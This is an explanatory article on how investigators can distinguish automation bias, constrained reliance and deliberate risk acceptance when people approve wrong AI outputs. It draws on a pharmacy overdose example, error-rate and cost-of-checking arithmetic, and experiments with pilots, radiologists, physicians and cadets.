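# Telling automation bias from deliberate risk acceptance in AI incident investigations

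## What separates over-trusting an AI system from accepting its error rate?

In many organisations, an AI system now proposes decisions and a person approves them before they take effect. When a person approves a wrong proposal and someone is harmed, investigators have to explain the approval. The person may have trusted the system more than it deserved, which human-factors researchers call automation bias. Or the person may have known that the system makes errors and gone ahead anyway, which risk managers call risk acceptance. The blame and the remedy differ between the two cases, but the records can be identical.

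Suppose an AI system screens prescriptions for a hospital pharmacist. It sends those it marks "hold" to a colleague for a full review and those it marks "release" to her for approval. During an eight-hour shift, she approves 200 releases. One was for a dose ten times too high, and the patient is now in intensive care. The log for her shift lists each prescription number with the word "approved".

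That log is compatible with several quite different accounts of what happened:

- She believed that the output was right, and nothing prompted her to look further.
- She knew that a small share of releases are wrong and decided to go on approving them without a check of her own.
- She had no time or means to check. Two hundred prescriptions in eight hours leave 2.4 minutes each, and the patient's weight may have sat in a database she could not open. This is reliance under constraint: following an output because there was no time, means or authority to check it.
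- Someone had given her a false error rate. She relied on the system as much as that figure justified, and the figure was wrong.

She may also have checked the dose properly and made the same mistake as the AI system. That would be an ordinary pharmacy error in which the system played little part, and the log would look the same.

### The basic terms

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output more than its reliability warrants and to discount or not seek contrary information. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), users with this bias watch both the system and the task less closely, delegate more to the system than it was designed to handle, and in severe cases trust it over contrary evidence. By this definition, relying heavily on a very reliable system is not a bias, even if the system then fails. Whether a check was worth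 making is a separate question, covered in the next section.

Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong output, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The pharmacist made a commission error, since she followed an explicit recommendation to release. If the software had displayed only warnings, the same overdose would have reached the patient through an omission error. The labels therefore describe the form of a mistake, which depends partly on the interface. They do not show what the person was thinking, because someone who knowingly accepts a risk can also make either error.

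Complacency, in human-factors research, means monitoring an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. This makes it hard to distinguish from relying on the system because time or attention is limited. If the pharmacist was answering the ward telephones while she approved prescriptions, she may have checked them less than she should have, or as much as she could.

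Accepting a risk means knowing about it and deciding to proceed without reducing it further. Evidence of either the knowledge or the decision can be hard to find. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that organisations working with AI often set their risk tolerance (the level of risk they are willing to accept) implicitly through policies and practices. A hospital can therefore accept a risk without writing the decision down.

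Over-trust and acceptance can also coexist, although their definitions suggest a neater separation. The pharmacist may know that about one release in 2,000 is wrong and still believe that each prescription in front of her is fine, because knowing the overall rate is compatible with trusting each individual approval. Proof that she had read the error rate would therefore not show that she weighed it when she approved the overdose. If she missed a warning sign, that proof would not rule out excessive trust as the reason.

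Over-trust and risk acceptance can appear together, as in an email that Kahn and colleagues quote. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system and reported that he "got so comfortable" with it that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls. He added, "I know, I know, not a recommended use". His comfort suggests over-trust, but the aside suggests he knew he was misusing the system. Bengio and colleagues cite a similarly ambiguous experiment, in which 2,784 people did an AI-assisted annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if they thought well of AI, or if correcting took extra effort. The effect of attitude looks like over-trust, but the effect of effort could equally come, at least in part, from people who suspected an error and let it pass.

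### What an error rate is a rate of

An error rate is the share of a system's outputs that are wrong. It means little without knowing which outputs it covers, and on what data and under what conditions it was measured. A single overall accuracy figure combines outputs that deserve very different degrees of trust.

Suppose the hospital tested the system on 10,000 past prescriptions, of which 50 were dangerous. The system caught 90% of the dangerous ones and raised a false alarm on 2% of the safe ones.

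| Output | Dangerous | Sound | Total | Share of these outputs that were wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hold | 45 | 199 | 244 | 82% |
| Release | 5 | 9,751 | 9,756 | 0.05% |

The system was right 9,796 times in 10,000, so the supplier can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 98%. Yet four in five holds were wrong, because there are so many more sound prescriptions than dangerous ones that false alarms on just 2% of the sound ones outnumber the dangerous ones. The chance that a hold is justified is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of cases that are dangerous, d is the share of those that the system detects, and f is its false-alarm rate on sound cases. Here that is 0.0045 / 0.0244, or about 18%.

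The relevant error rate for the pharmacist is about one wrong release in 2,000, or roughly one every ten shifts at 200 releases a shift. She could not have derived this from "98% accurate", which, taken at face value, might have led her to expect four wrong releases in every 200. An investigator who finds the 98% figure in her training slides therefore still does not know what risk she thought she was taking.

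The rate also depends on the setting. If the same system were used on a ward where 10% of prescriptions are dangerous, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, its overall accuracy would barely change, from 98% to 97%. But the share of releases that are wrong would rise about twentyfold, from 0.05% to 1.1%. A pharmacist who transferred to that ward and kept her old habits would be over-trusting the system.

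Sometimes the error rate is in dispute. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells AI documentation tools to hospitals, put its products' "severe hallucination rate" (serious invented content) at less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, called the company's error metrics "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its rate. In the pharmacy, a promise of one wrong release in 100,000 would lead a person to expect one every 500 shifts, or more than two years of work. If that promise was false, someone who relaxed because of it reasoned well from a bad number, and neither "automation bias" nor "risk acceptance" describes the mistake.

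### Different people, different knowledge

The pharmacist, her supervisor and the hospital's managers may have known different things. The managers may have seen the full table before they bought the system, the supervisor may have known only that the rota left 2.4 minutes per prescription, and the pharmacist may have heard only that the system was "98% accurate". If so, no single label fits the whole event, because the managers accepted a risk, the supervisor created a constraint, and the pharmacist may have over-trusted the system or may simply have believed what she heard.

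The British Post Office scandal shows how applying a single label to everyone involved can mislead, although the software, an accounting system called Horizon, was not AI. Kahn and colleagues present it as a notable case of automation bias, in which users accepted the system's errors despite substantial evidence against them and 736 people who ran local branches faced wrongful prosecution. That may well describe many of those who relied on the accounts, but not all of them. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the roll-out that Horizon could produce illusory losses in branch accounts, and that a number of Post Office employees, both senior and junior, "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the system was capable of such errors. The BBC reported that the Post Office nonetheless maintained what the inquiry called a fiction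 that Horizon's data was always accurate.

The inquiry's phrase covers both knowing and failing to know what one should, which the law treats differently, as a later section explains. It also shows why "the Post Office trusted its computer too much" is an inadequate finding. When an organisation's own staff know about the errors, better-calibrated trust among its other users will not fix the problem.

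### Why the answer matters

Over-trust is a fault in what people believe or notice, so the remedies aim to correct their beliefs and direct their attention. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, clear communication from vendors about what a system can and cannot do, and interfaces designed consistently around human factors. They also recommend that organisations review their own policies, because training and procedures can teach people to rely too much on a system.

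The training would not help a pharmacist who already knew the error rate and chose to proceed. If she was following hospital policy, the managers have to either change the policy, for example by requiring a second check for the most dangerous drugs or reducing the number of prescriptions per shift, or openly accept five missed errors in 10,000 prescriptions and answer for that decision. If she broke the policy, she is personally accountable. If she relied on the system because she lacked the time, access or authority to do otherwise, she needs whichever was missing. If she was given a false error rate, whoever supplied it has to correct it.

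Mistaking one for the other can leave the cause of an accident in place. A hospital that retrains staff who were short of time will have the same accident again, because they will still be short of time. A hospital that disciplines a pharmacist for trusting a figure it gave her leaves that figure in place for her successor. For decisions made higher up, Bengio and colleagues report that no established mechanism exists for validating the risk acceptance decisions that AI developers make before releasing a system.

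### Judging with the outcome in view

Investigators read the log already knowing which of the 200 approvals was wrong. The pharmacist did not know this, and knowing it distorts an investigator's judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when the odds at the time are known and fixed.

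In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, Fischhoff (2003) gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Each description had four possible endings, and the students estimated how likely each had been. Some students were told no ending, while others were told that one of the four had happened, whether or not it had. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told an ending rated it as more likely than students who were told none did, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Students who were told that the British had won put the likelihood of that ending at 57%, compared with 34% among those told no ending. A second group, asked to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, still overestimated what they would have foreseen.

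The study found that the less likely an outcome had seemed, the more being told it had happened raised readers' estimates of its odds. This matters for AI incidents because a wrong output from a reliable system is unlikely. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts readers thought were important. They judged the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" much more relevant if they believed the British had won. Similarly, an unusual blood result that was one of dozens of numbers on the pharmacist's screen may look like an obvious warning a month later.

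Nobody knows how large the effect is in a real inquiry. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication that succeeded and two that failed, in 2024 and 2025. The successful one, with 890 participants, repeated the experiment closest to an investigator's task, in which people try to set the outcome aside.

The evidence for outcome bias is firmer. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Every version of the case stated the risk. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending,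 and found a large effect. The effect held even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

They also asked whether most people in the same situation would have gone ahead, and the answers varied with the outcome. This is a problem for the substitution test, a common tool in accident reviews, in which reviewers judge whether comparable, competent people would have acted the same way in the same situation. Reviewers who know about the harm may answer differently from those who do not.

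People can also give too much credit for checking. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a patient had a 5% chance of cancer, and an X-ray detected 80% of cancers with a 20% false-alarm rate. By the formula above, a positive result would have raised the chance to only about 17%, below the 20% at which doctor and patient had agreed to treat. The test could not change the decision, but participants still rated the physician who ordered it well above the one who did not. A reviewer who approves an AI output without looking at the patient's file may likewise be rated below one who looks, whether or not the file would have revealed anything.

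Baron and Hershey allow, however, that an outcome can properly inform someone judging a decision without knowing what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to conceal it. Here, the overdose is a good reason to doubt a supplier who promised that wrong releases occur only once in 100,000. At that rate, the chance of finding one in a shift of 200 would be 0.2%, compared with nearly 10% at a rate of one in 2,000. But the overdose is weak evidence of what the pharmacist believed when she approved the dose, since she would have approved it under any of the explanations.

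## When is it reasonable to act on an output without checking it?

Checking takes time, and nobody can check everything. Before investigators attribute an unchecked approval to over-trust or an accepted risk, they need to know whether a check was worth making. Comparing the time a check would have taken with the harm it could have prevented gives a first answer.

### A rule for a single output

Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, given what the operator could see. Let q be the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss avoided by catching it, and c the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is pL. With one, the operator pays c and still suffers the errors that the check misses, for a total of c + p(1 − q)L. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

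p × q × L > c

Suppose a check costs $10 in staff time and catches 80% of errors, and an error that gets through costs $1,000. Checking then saves money on average when p, the probability that an output is wrong, exceeds 10 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 1.25%.

Suppose a reviewer believes that 0.5% of the outputs she approves are wrong. If she is right, a check saves $4 on average and costs $10, so it is reasonable to skip it. But if her documentation gave an error rate of 10%, a check would have saved $80 on average, and she over-trusted the system. If a colleague knew the 10% figure and skipped a check they could have done, they accepted the risk. Both reviewers gave up the same average saving of $80 and differed only in what they believed about the error rate.

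The other explanations for the pharmacist's approval also fit the rule. If the supplier gave her a false error rate, she had the wrong p. If she had no access to the patient's weight, q was close to zero. If checking one prescription meant rushing the next five, c included the errors she would have missed in those five. A low q or a high c can excuse the pharmacist, but it counts against whoever arranged the work.

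A low error rate is not enough to make skipping checks reasonable either. In the pharmacy, about one release in 2,000 was wrong. If a check again costs $10 and catches 80% of errors, checking every release is worth the cost once the average dangerous release does more than $25,000 of harm, which is plausible if some of them put patients in intensive care. The pharmacist could have trusted the system exactly as much as it deserved and still followed a practice that was too risky.

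### What a warning sign changes

The chance that a particular output is wrong can differ greatly from the average error rate. Suppose the average is 0.5%, and the reviewer notices that the system has left the patient's weight blank, which happens in 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones. Among 10,000 outputs, the weight would be blank in 30 of the 50 wrong ones and about 498 of the 9,950 correct ones, so the chance that this output is wrong is 30 in 528, or 5.7%. A check is now worth about $45, and skipping it is no longer reasonable. Even a much weaker sign, about two and a half times as common among wrong outputs as among correct ones, would raise the chance to the 1.25% threshold.

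The absence of a warning sign also matters. The colleague who knew the 10% figure might say that this output looked normal. He would have a fair point, because the chance of an error fell from 10% to about 4.5% if the weight was filled in. But even at 4.5%, a check was still worth more than three times its cost.

To use this reasoning, investigators need to find out how often the same sign appeared on outputs that were fine. Someone who studies only the fatal prescription sees one blank field and one overdose, and misses the hundreds of blank fields on prescriptions that were fine. Counting those helps guard against hindsight bias.

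### Who bears the loss

An error often harms someone other than the person who would have spent time checking for it, as when a pharmacist approves an overdose for a patient. If the pharmacist counted only her own loss, say a reprimand she would pay $50 to avoid, her threshold would rise from 1.25% to 25%. She could then approve outputs with a known 10% error rate without checking them. Her arithmetic would be correct, but she would be accepting a risk on the patient's behalf. Investigators who apply the rule should therefore state whose losses they have included, and they should include the patient's.

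Even with everyone's losses included, the rule cannot determine what risk one person may impose on another, because it ignores who gains, who loses, and whether they agreed to the risk. In Baron and Hershey's X-ray example, the doctor and patient had agreed on a threshold for treatment, whereas the pharmacy's patients agreed to nothing and may not know that software screens their prescriptions.

Someone also has to choose a dollar value for the harm, L. If L is $10,000 instead of $1,000, the threshold falls to 0.125%, so this choice largely determines how much risk patients will bear. The hospital should make it openly, because a pharmacist cannot sensibly make it 200 times a shift.

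### Why a missed fault does not prove complacency

If the true error rate is 0.5% and there are no warning signs, a reviewer who follows the rule perfectly will still approve one wrong output in every 200, on average. Those mistakes are an expected result of a sensible policy. The human-factors researchers Moray and Inagaki made a similar argument in 2000 about people who monitor automated equipment, and Moray developed it in 2003.

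Suppose an operator watches several displays, and the best way to divide her attention is to glance at one gauge every 30 seconds. A fault that shows for only 10 seconds has a two-in-three chance of falling between glances, so she will miss most such faults even while doing the job as well as anyone could. An investigator would have to show that she looked less often than the best strategy required before calling her complacent. Moray used "complacent" for people who look too seldom, "eutectic" for those who follow the best strategy, and "sceptical" for those who look too often.

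How investigators describe an operator's behaviour affects who is blamed as well as whether the finding is accurate. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's objection that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design.

Applying this argument requires working out the best strategy. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, did this for a flight simulation with three equally important tasks: steering with a joystick, keeping two fuel tanks within limits and watching four engine gauges. The automation normally corrects an abnormal gauge. When it fails to, the participant has 10 seconds to step in. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had run an experiment with this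 kind of simulation and concluded, mainly from the failures participants missed, that automation with constant reliability had made them complacent.

Bagheri and Jamieson measured how performance on each task depends on how often a person looks at it. In pilot sessions, people looked at one display at a pace set by a metronome, while the researchers recorded what they missed. For each task, they fitted a curve of performance loss, from 1 for someone who never looks to 0 for someone who looks constantly. They then searched for the combination of looking rates with the lowest total loss, assuming that a person can look at one display per second. The best strategy was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the steering display every 1.5 seconds and the fuel display every 8.5 seconds.

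The best checking rate was almost the same whether the automation corrected 87.5% of malfunctions or only 56.25%, although the checking rule calls for fewer checks of more reliable systems. This is probably because the model assigns the same total penalty to missing every automation failure, whether there are two in ten minutes, as at the higher reliability, or seven, as at the lower. If each missed failure carried a fixed penalty instead, the best strategy would be to check the more reliable automation less often. The benchmark's validity therefore depends on its assumptions about the consequences of missed failures.

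In a companion paper, *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (2004), Bagheri and Jamieson tested the complacency finding by repeating the 1993 experiment with 24 people and tracking their eye movements over two hours. The six people whose automation stayed 87.5% reliable caught the fewest failures and looked at the gauges least often, which on its own suggests complacency. But the intervals between their looks lengthened only during the first 30 minutes, then shortened towards those of the other groups. They also did not report significantly more trust in the automation, although the experiment was too small to rule out a difference.

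Measured against the model, this group divided its attention less efficiently than the others, but it became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson consider this inconsistent with complacency. The improvement is good evidence against the idea that reliable automation gradually made these participants complacent. It is weaker evidence that they were never complacent, because people can look too seldom for half an hour before they improve. They were also new to the simulation, so they may simply have been learning how to divide their attention.

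No real operator could match the 4.3-second schedule, because people have to look away from the screen to use the keyboard. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore treat it as a reference for comparing strategies, not as a target. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary from the University of Chichester, also argues that perfect vigilance is impossible. An investigator who compares the pharmacist with someone who stays fully alert for eight hours is holding her to a standard that no one can meet.

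### Measuring reliance over many decisions

Researchers who study AI advice usually call reliance appropriate when people accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones. By that standard, accepting a wrong output is always over-reliance, however good the reasons for accepting it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that this definition can produce contradictions. When a person working with an AI system does worse than the system alone, the person seems to rely on it too little. Yet in several such experiments, most of the losses came from accepting wrong recommendations, which the definition counts as relying on it too much.

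They propose judging people against a rational decision-maker who has the same information. Their measure uses only the cases in which the person's own initial judgement differs from the recommendation, since otherwise there is no way to tell whose judgement the person followed. The reliance level is the share of these cases in which the person goes with the AI system. Guo and colleagues then compare four scores:

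- R₀ is the score from always following the AI system or always following one's own judgement, whichever is better.
- R is the score of a rational decision-maker who chooses between the two case by case.
- Rᵐ is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI system as often as this person does.
- B is the person's actual score.

The *reliance loss*, (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀), is the loss from following the system too often or too rarely. The *discrimination loss*, (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀), is the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

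Suppose two reviewers each disagree with an AI system 100 times, and each time either the reviewer or the system is right. For each reviewer, 50 cases have no warning sign, and the system is right in 45 of them. The other 50 have a warning sign, and the system is right in 10. If one reviewer always follows the system, they make 55 correct decisions, while a reviewer who follows it only when there is no warning sign makes 85.

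| | Follows the system, no warning sign | Follows the system, warning sign | Correct decisions | Best possible at that reliance level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewer A | 50 | 20 | 73 | 73 | 40% | 0% |
| Reviewer B | 40 | 10 | 71 | 85 | 0% | 47% |

The two reviewers do almost equally well but need different help. Reviewer A follows the system too often and should override it more. Reviewer B follows it exactly as often as a rational person would, but in the wrong cases, so she needs to learn which outputs to doubt rather than to trust the system less overall.

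Distinguishing reliance loss from discrimination loss changed the interpretation of an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues, who ran it, suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the system too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on it too much but lost little by it. Most of the loss came from misjudging which recommendations to accept. In another experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, people who made their own prediction before seeing the system's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

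The measure has two large limitations for an investigator. It requires many decisions and a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI output, which a log containing only the word "approved" does not provide. It also measures what people do, but not why they do it. Reviewer A might follow the system too often because she overestimates it, or because she knows its error rate and does not think overriding it is worth the trouble. A high reliance loss could therefore reflect either over-trust or risk acceptance.

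### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Some researchers doubt that complacency explains accidents at all. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use it as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday idea that passes for a scientific one. They object that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. An investigator might say that a pharmacist missed an overdose because she was complacent, when his only evidence of complacency is that she missed it. Dekker and Hollnagel also argue that folk models cannot be falsified and that people easily stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover. They recommend paying less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to the characteristics of people's performance.

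Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending research on trust in automation, situation awareness and mental workload. They cited a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure these states through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, separately from how well people perform. They also argued that the concepts yield predictions that can be proved wrong. The later review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* makes one such prediction, that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

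The reply succeeds where researchers have evidence of complacency other than the missed fault. In Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment, for example, the eye-tracking data could have supported the complacency explanation but partly contradicted it. Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism still applies to an accident report that infers complacency from the accident. But their remedy would not be enough here, because the reviewer who believed the error rate was 0.5% and the colleague who knew it was 10% performed identically. Investigators can distinguish them only by finding out what they believed.

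In 2012 Gemma Innes-Jones, then at the consultancy LR Scandpower, suggested a more useful replacement. She recommended asking whether people failed to perceive a risk, or perceived it and tolerated it, Aerossurance reports. That is close to the distinction between over-trust and risk acceptance. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch considered her approach in a report on track workers who were nearly hit by trains. In incidents going back to 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, recorded in 75% of cases. The investigators judged that five of the ten recent near misses they examined might have been prevented if safety controllers or signallers had perceived the risks better.

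In one of the ten, a team near Bessacarr in Doncaster had a near miss in May 2015 while walking back from a work site with trains running. They had walked back the same way earlier without incident, so they assumed it would be fine after lunch. They all agreed that complacency was a factor, but that doesn't show whether they thought there was no real danger or knew the danger and judged it small enough to accept.

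## What does automation bias look like in experiments?

Laboratory researchers can observe much of what an accident investigator has to infer. They choose which output will be wrong, and they can record what each participant looked at, how long they took and what they decided. An output made wrong on purpose is called a seeded error, and workplaces can also use seeded errors to test their own reviewers. The experiments clearly show that people follow wrong outputs, but they show much less about why, because few of the researchers asked participants what they knew when they approved the output.

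### Early experiments with pilots and students

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, studied pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays replace most of the dials. The pilots flew scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors. Making pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. In a later analysis, however, the researchers found that pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other cues more often and made fewer errors.

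Mosier and colleagues also found that when the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who tells an accident investigator that he saw a confirming signal may therefore be sincere but wrong, so his account does not prove that he checked.

In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment testing whether people miss more events with an automated aid than without one. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Over eight trials, 100 events required them to press a button. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges and the map were always right.

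At six events the aid gave no prompt, and students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. At another six events the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average.

The students underrated the aid, estimating that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They still followed it against instruments they knew to be perfect, so an inflated belief in the aid does not explain their errors. Beliefs did play some part, since students who estimated a higher error rate for the aid made fewer commission errors. But students also made more of these errors if they agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Someone who off-loads responsibility may have stopped paying attention, or may have decided to let the machine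 do the job and accept its mistakes.

The aided students did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for the unaided students, but Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a warning about cockpit design. A student who had decided at the start to obey the aid blindly would have scored 88, and that policy would not have been foolish when nothing was at stake but a button press.

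Skitka then tested what happens when people see the error rates as they choose. Seventy other students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer and gauges disagreed about which engine was failing. For each choice, they read how reliable the computer and the gauges were. Most followed whichever source was more reliable, and on average they did not favour the computer. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they fail to look at other sources, not because they look and then discount them. The choices were imaginary, which weakens the conclusion. Still, a person who reads the error rate when choosing is much closer to risk acceptance than one who saw it in training a year earlier.

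In an experiment with 144 students, working alone or in pairs, telling them to verify an automated aid's instructions did not significantly reduce commission errors. Those told that they *must* verify made 3.31 errors out of six on average, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they *could*. Adding a second crew member or displaying the word "Verify" on the screen did not help either. Only explicit training about omission and commission errors reduced commission errors, to 2.59. So if the hospital's manual orders pharmacists to verify every release, an unchecked approval is not good evidence of deliberate disobedience.

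### Opening the evidence without taking it in

Two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) show that commission errors don't come only from failing to look at contradicting information. Finding out whether the reviewer opened that information is therefore not enough to tell an investigator why the error happened.

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. Fourteen diagnosed faults by themselves, and 42 had an aid that proposed a diagnosis. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds, so the computer logged every reading each student opened. The students had passed a test on the system, and the researchers had told them that the aid was imperfect and that they should check its diagnoses. During the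 experiment, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students accepted.

Eleven of those 18 had opened all the readings needed to show that the diagnosis was wrong. Anyone who had only the log would probably conclude that these 11 had noticed the contradiction and gone ahead anyway.

In the second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then asked what the student had looked at and what it had shown. Of the eleven students who had accepted the diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the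 aid, and he could not give a clear reason for accepting its diagnosis.

Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". An investigator can use a log of opened screens to establish that the information was in front of the person, but not that the person understood it. The investigator would need to show that understanding before treating the approval as a knowing one. Five people are too few to say how often this happens elsewhere. Poor recall is also imperfect evidence of inattention, since four of the 77 students who had rejected the wrong diagnosis also failed to recall everything they had checked.

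The second experiment also separates being told about errors from seeing one. All 88 students had been told that the aid could fail. Nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. A reviewer with a signed training record may therefore be like the students who had only been told, in that knowing about possible errors has little effect on what she does.

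### Radiologists and physicians with AI advice

Research on AI systems has produced larger effects, partly because of how researchers set up the tests. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had simulated but the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

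According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped, but very experienced readers still rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

The ten correct suggestions gave the radiologists a reason to expect a very low error rate, but the system then got 30% of the remaining cases wrong. Some of the apparent over-trust may therefore have been a reasonable inference from a misleading sample.

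In July 2026, a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham published an eye-tracking study of mammogram readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined mammograms without help and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The final test set had 60 cases. Readers made more omission errors when the tool failed to mark a cancer, with the median share of cancers they found falling from 71% to 39%.

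False alarms did not cause the same harm. On healthy mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, readers cleared more cases with the tool than without it. False reassurance also appears to be more dangerous than false alarms when an AI system does the reviewing. In 16,572 code audits by language models, Liu and Gao (2026) found in *Trusting the Tool* that a tool's false assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, while its false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy.

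Trials with language models have since tested physicians who had good reason to know that the systems err. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted the system and that those exposed to the flawed suggestions had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores.

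Those physicians presumably knew in general that a language model can be wrong, and nobody made them use one. As with the pharmacist, these facts do not show whether a physician who copied a wrong diagnosis had doubted it at all.

Physicians' opinions of advice can also differ from what they do after reading it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians gave a diagnosis, read a model's answer and then tried again. When the model's answer was biased, their second diagnosis often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help. Yet they tended to rate the biased answers neutrally or negatively, which on its own could suggest that they had recognized the advice was flawed. The estimates are very imprecise, so the study is better evidence that this mismatch can occur than of how often it does.

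*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a Lahore University of Management Sciences trial that began in January 2026, should make it easier to establish what the physicians knew. It is designed to give them the model's baseline accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. A physician who follows a wrong suggestion shown with a low-confidence colour was warned about that particular output, though she may have looked at the colour without taking it in.

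### Changing an answer after advice

To tell whether advice changed someone's decision, researchers need to know what the person decided before receiving it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment on military decisions that recorded this initial answer. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had seven or ten seconds to judge whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people from a 2022 survey in nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

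On the easier pictures, which showed enough to verify the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials and members of the public in 9.0%. These percentages appear to count all trials, including those where the AI was right. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, based on a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores.

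The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This seems to overstate their distrust, because the paper defines following the advice as switching to it, so the figure seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The totals support this reading. Each cadet saw five easier pictures, and 44% of trials came with AI advice, which makes about 520 trials if none were excluded, and the analysis has 516. Guo and colleagues' measure avoids this problem by counting only disagreements, and anyone who counts a reviewer's overrides should do the same.

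Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. Members of the public changed theirs at almost the same rate under both descriptions. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. However, the researchers had randomised whether each recommendation was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, and a cadet who followed its wrong advice had responded sensibly to a false description.

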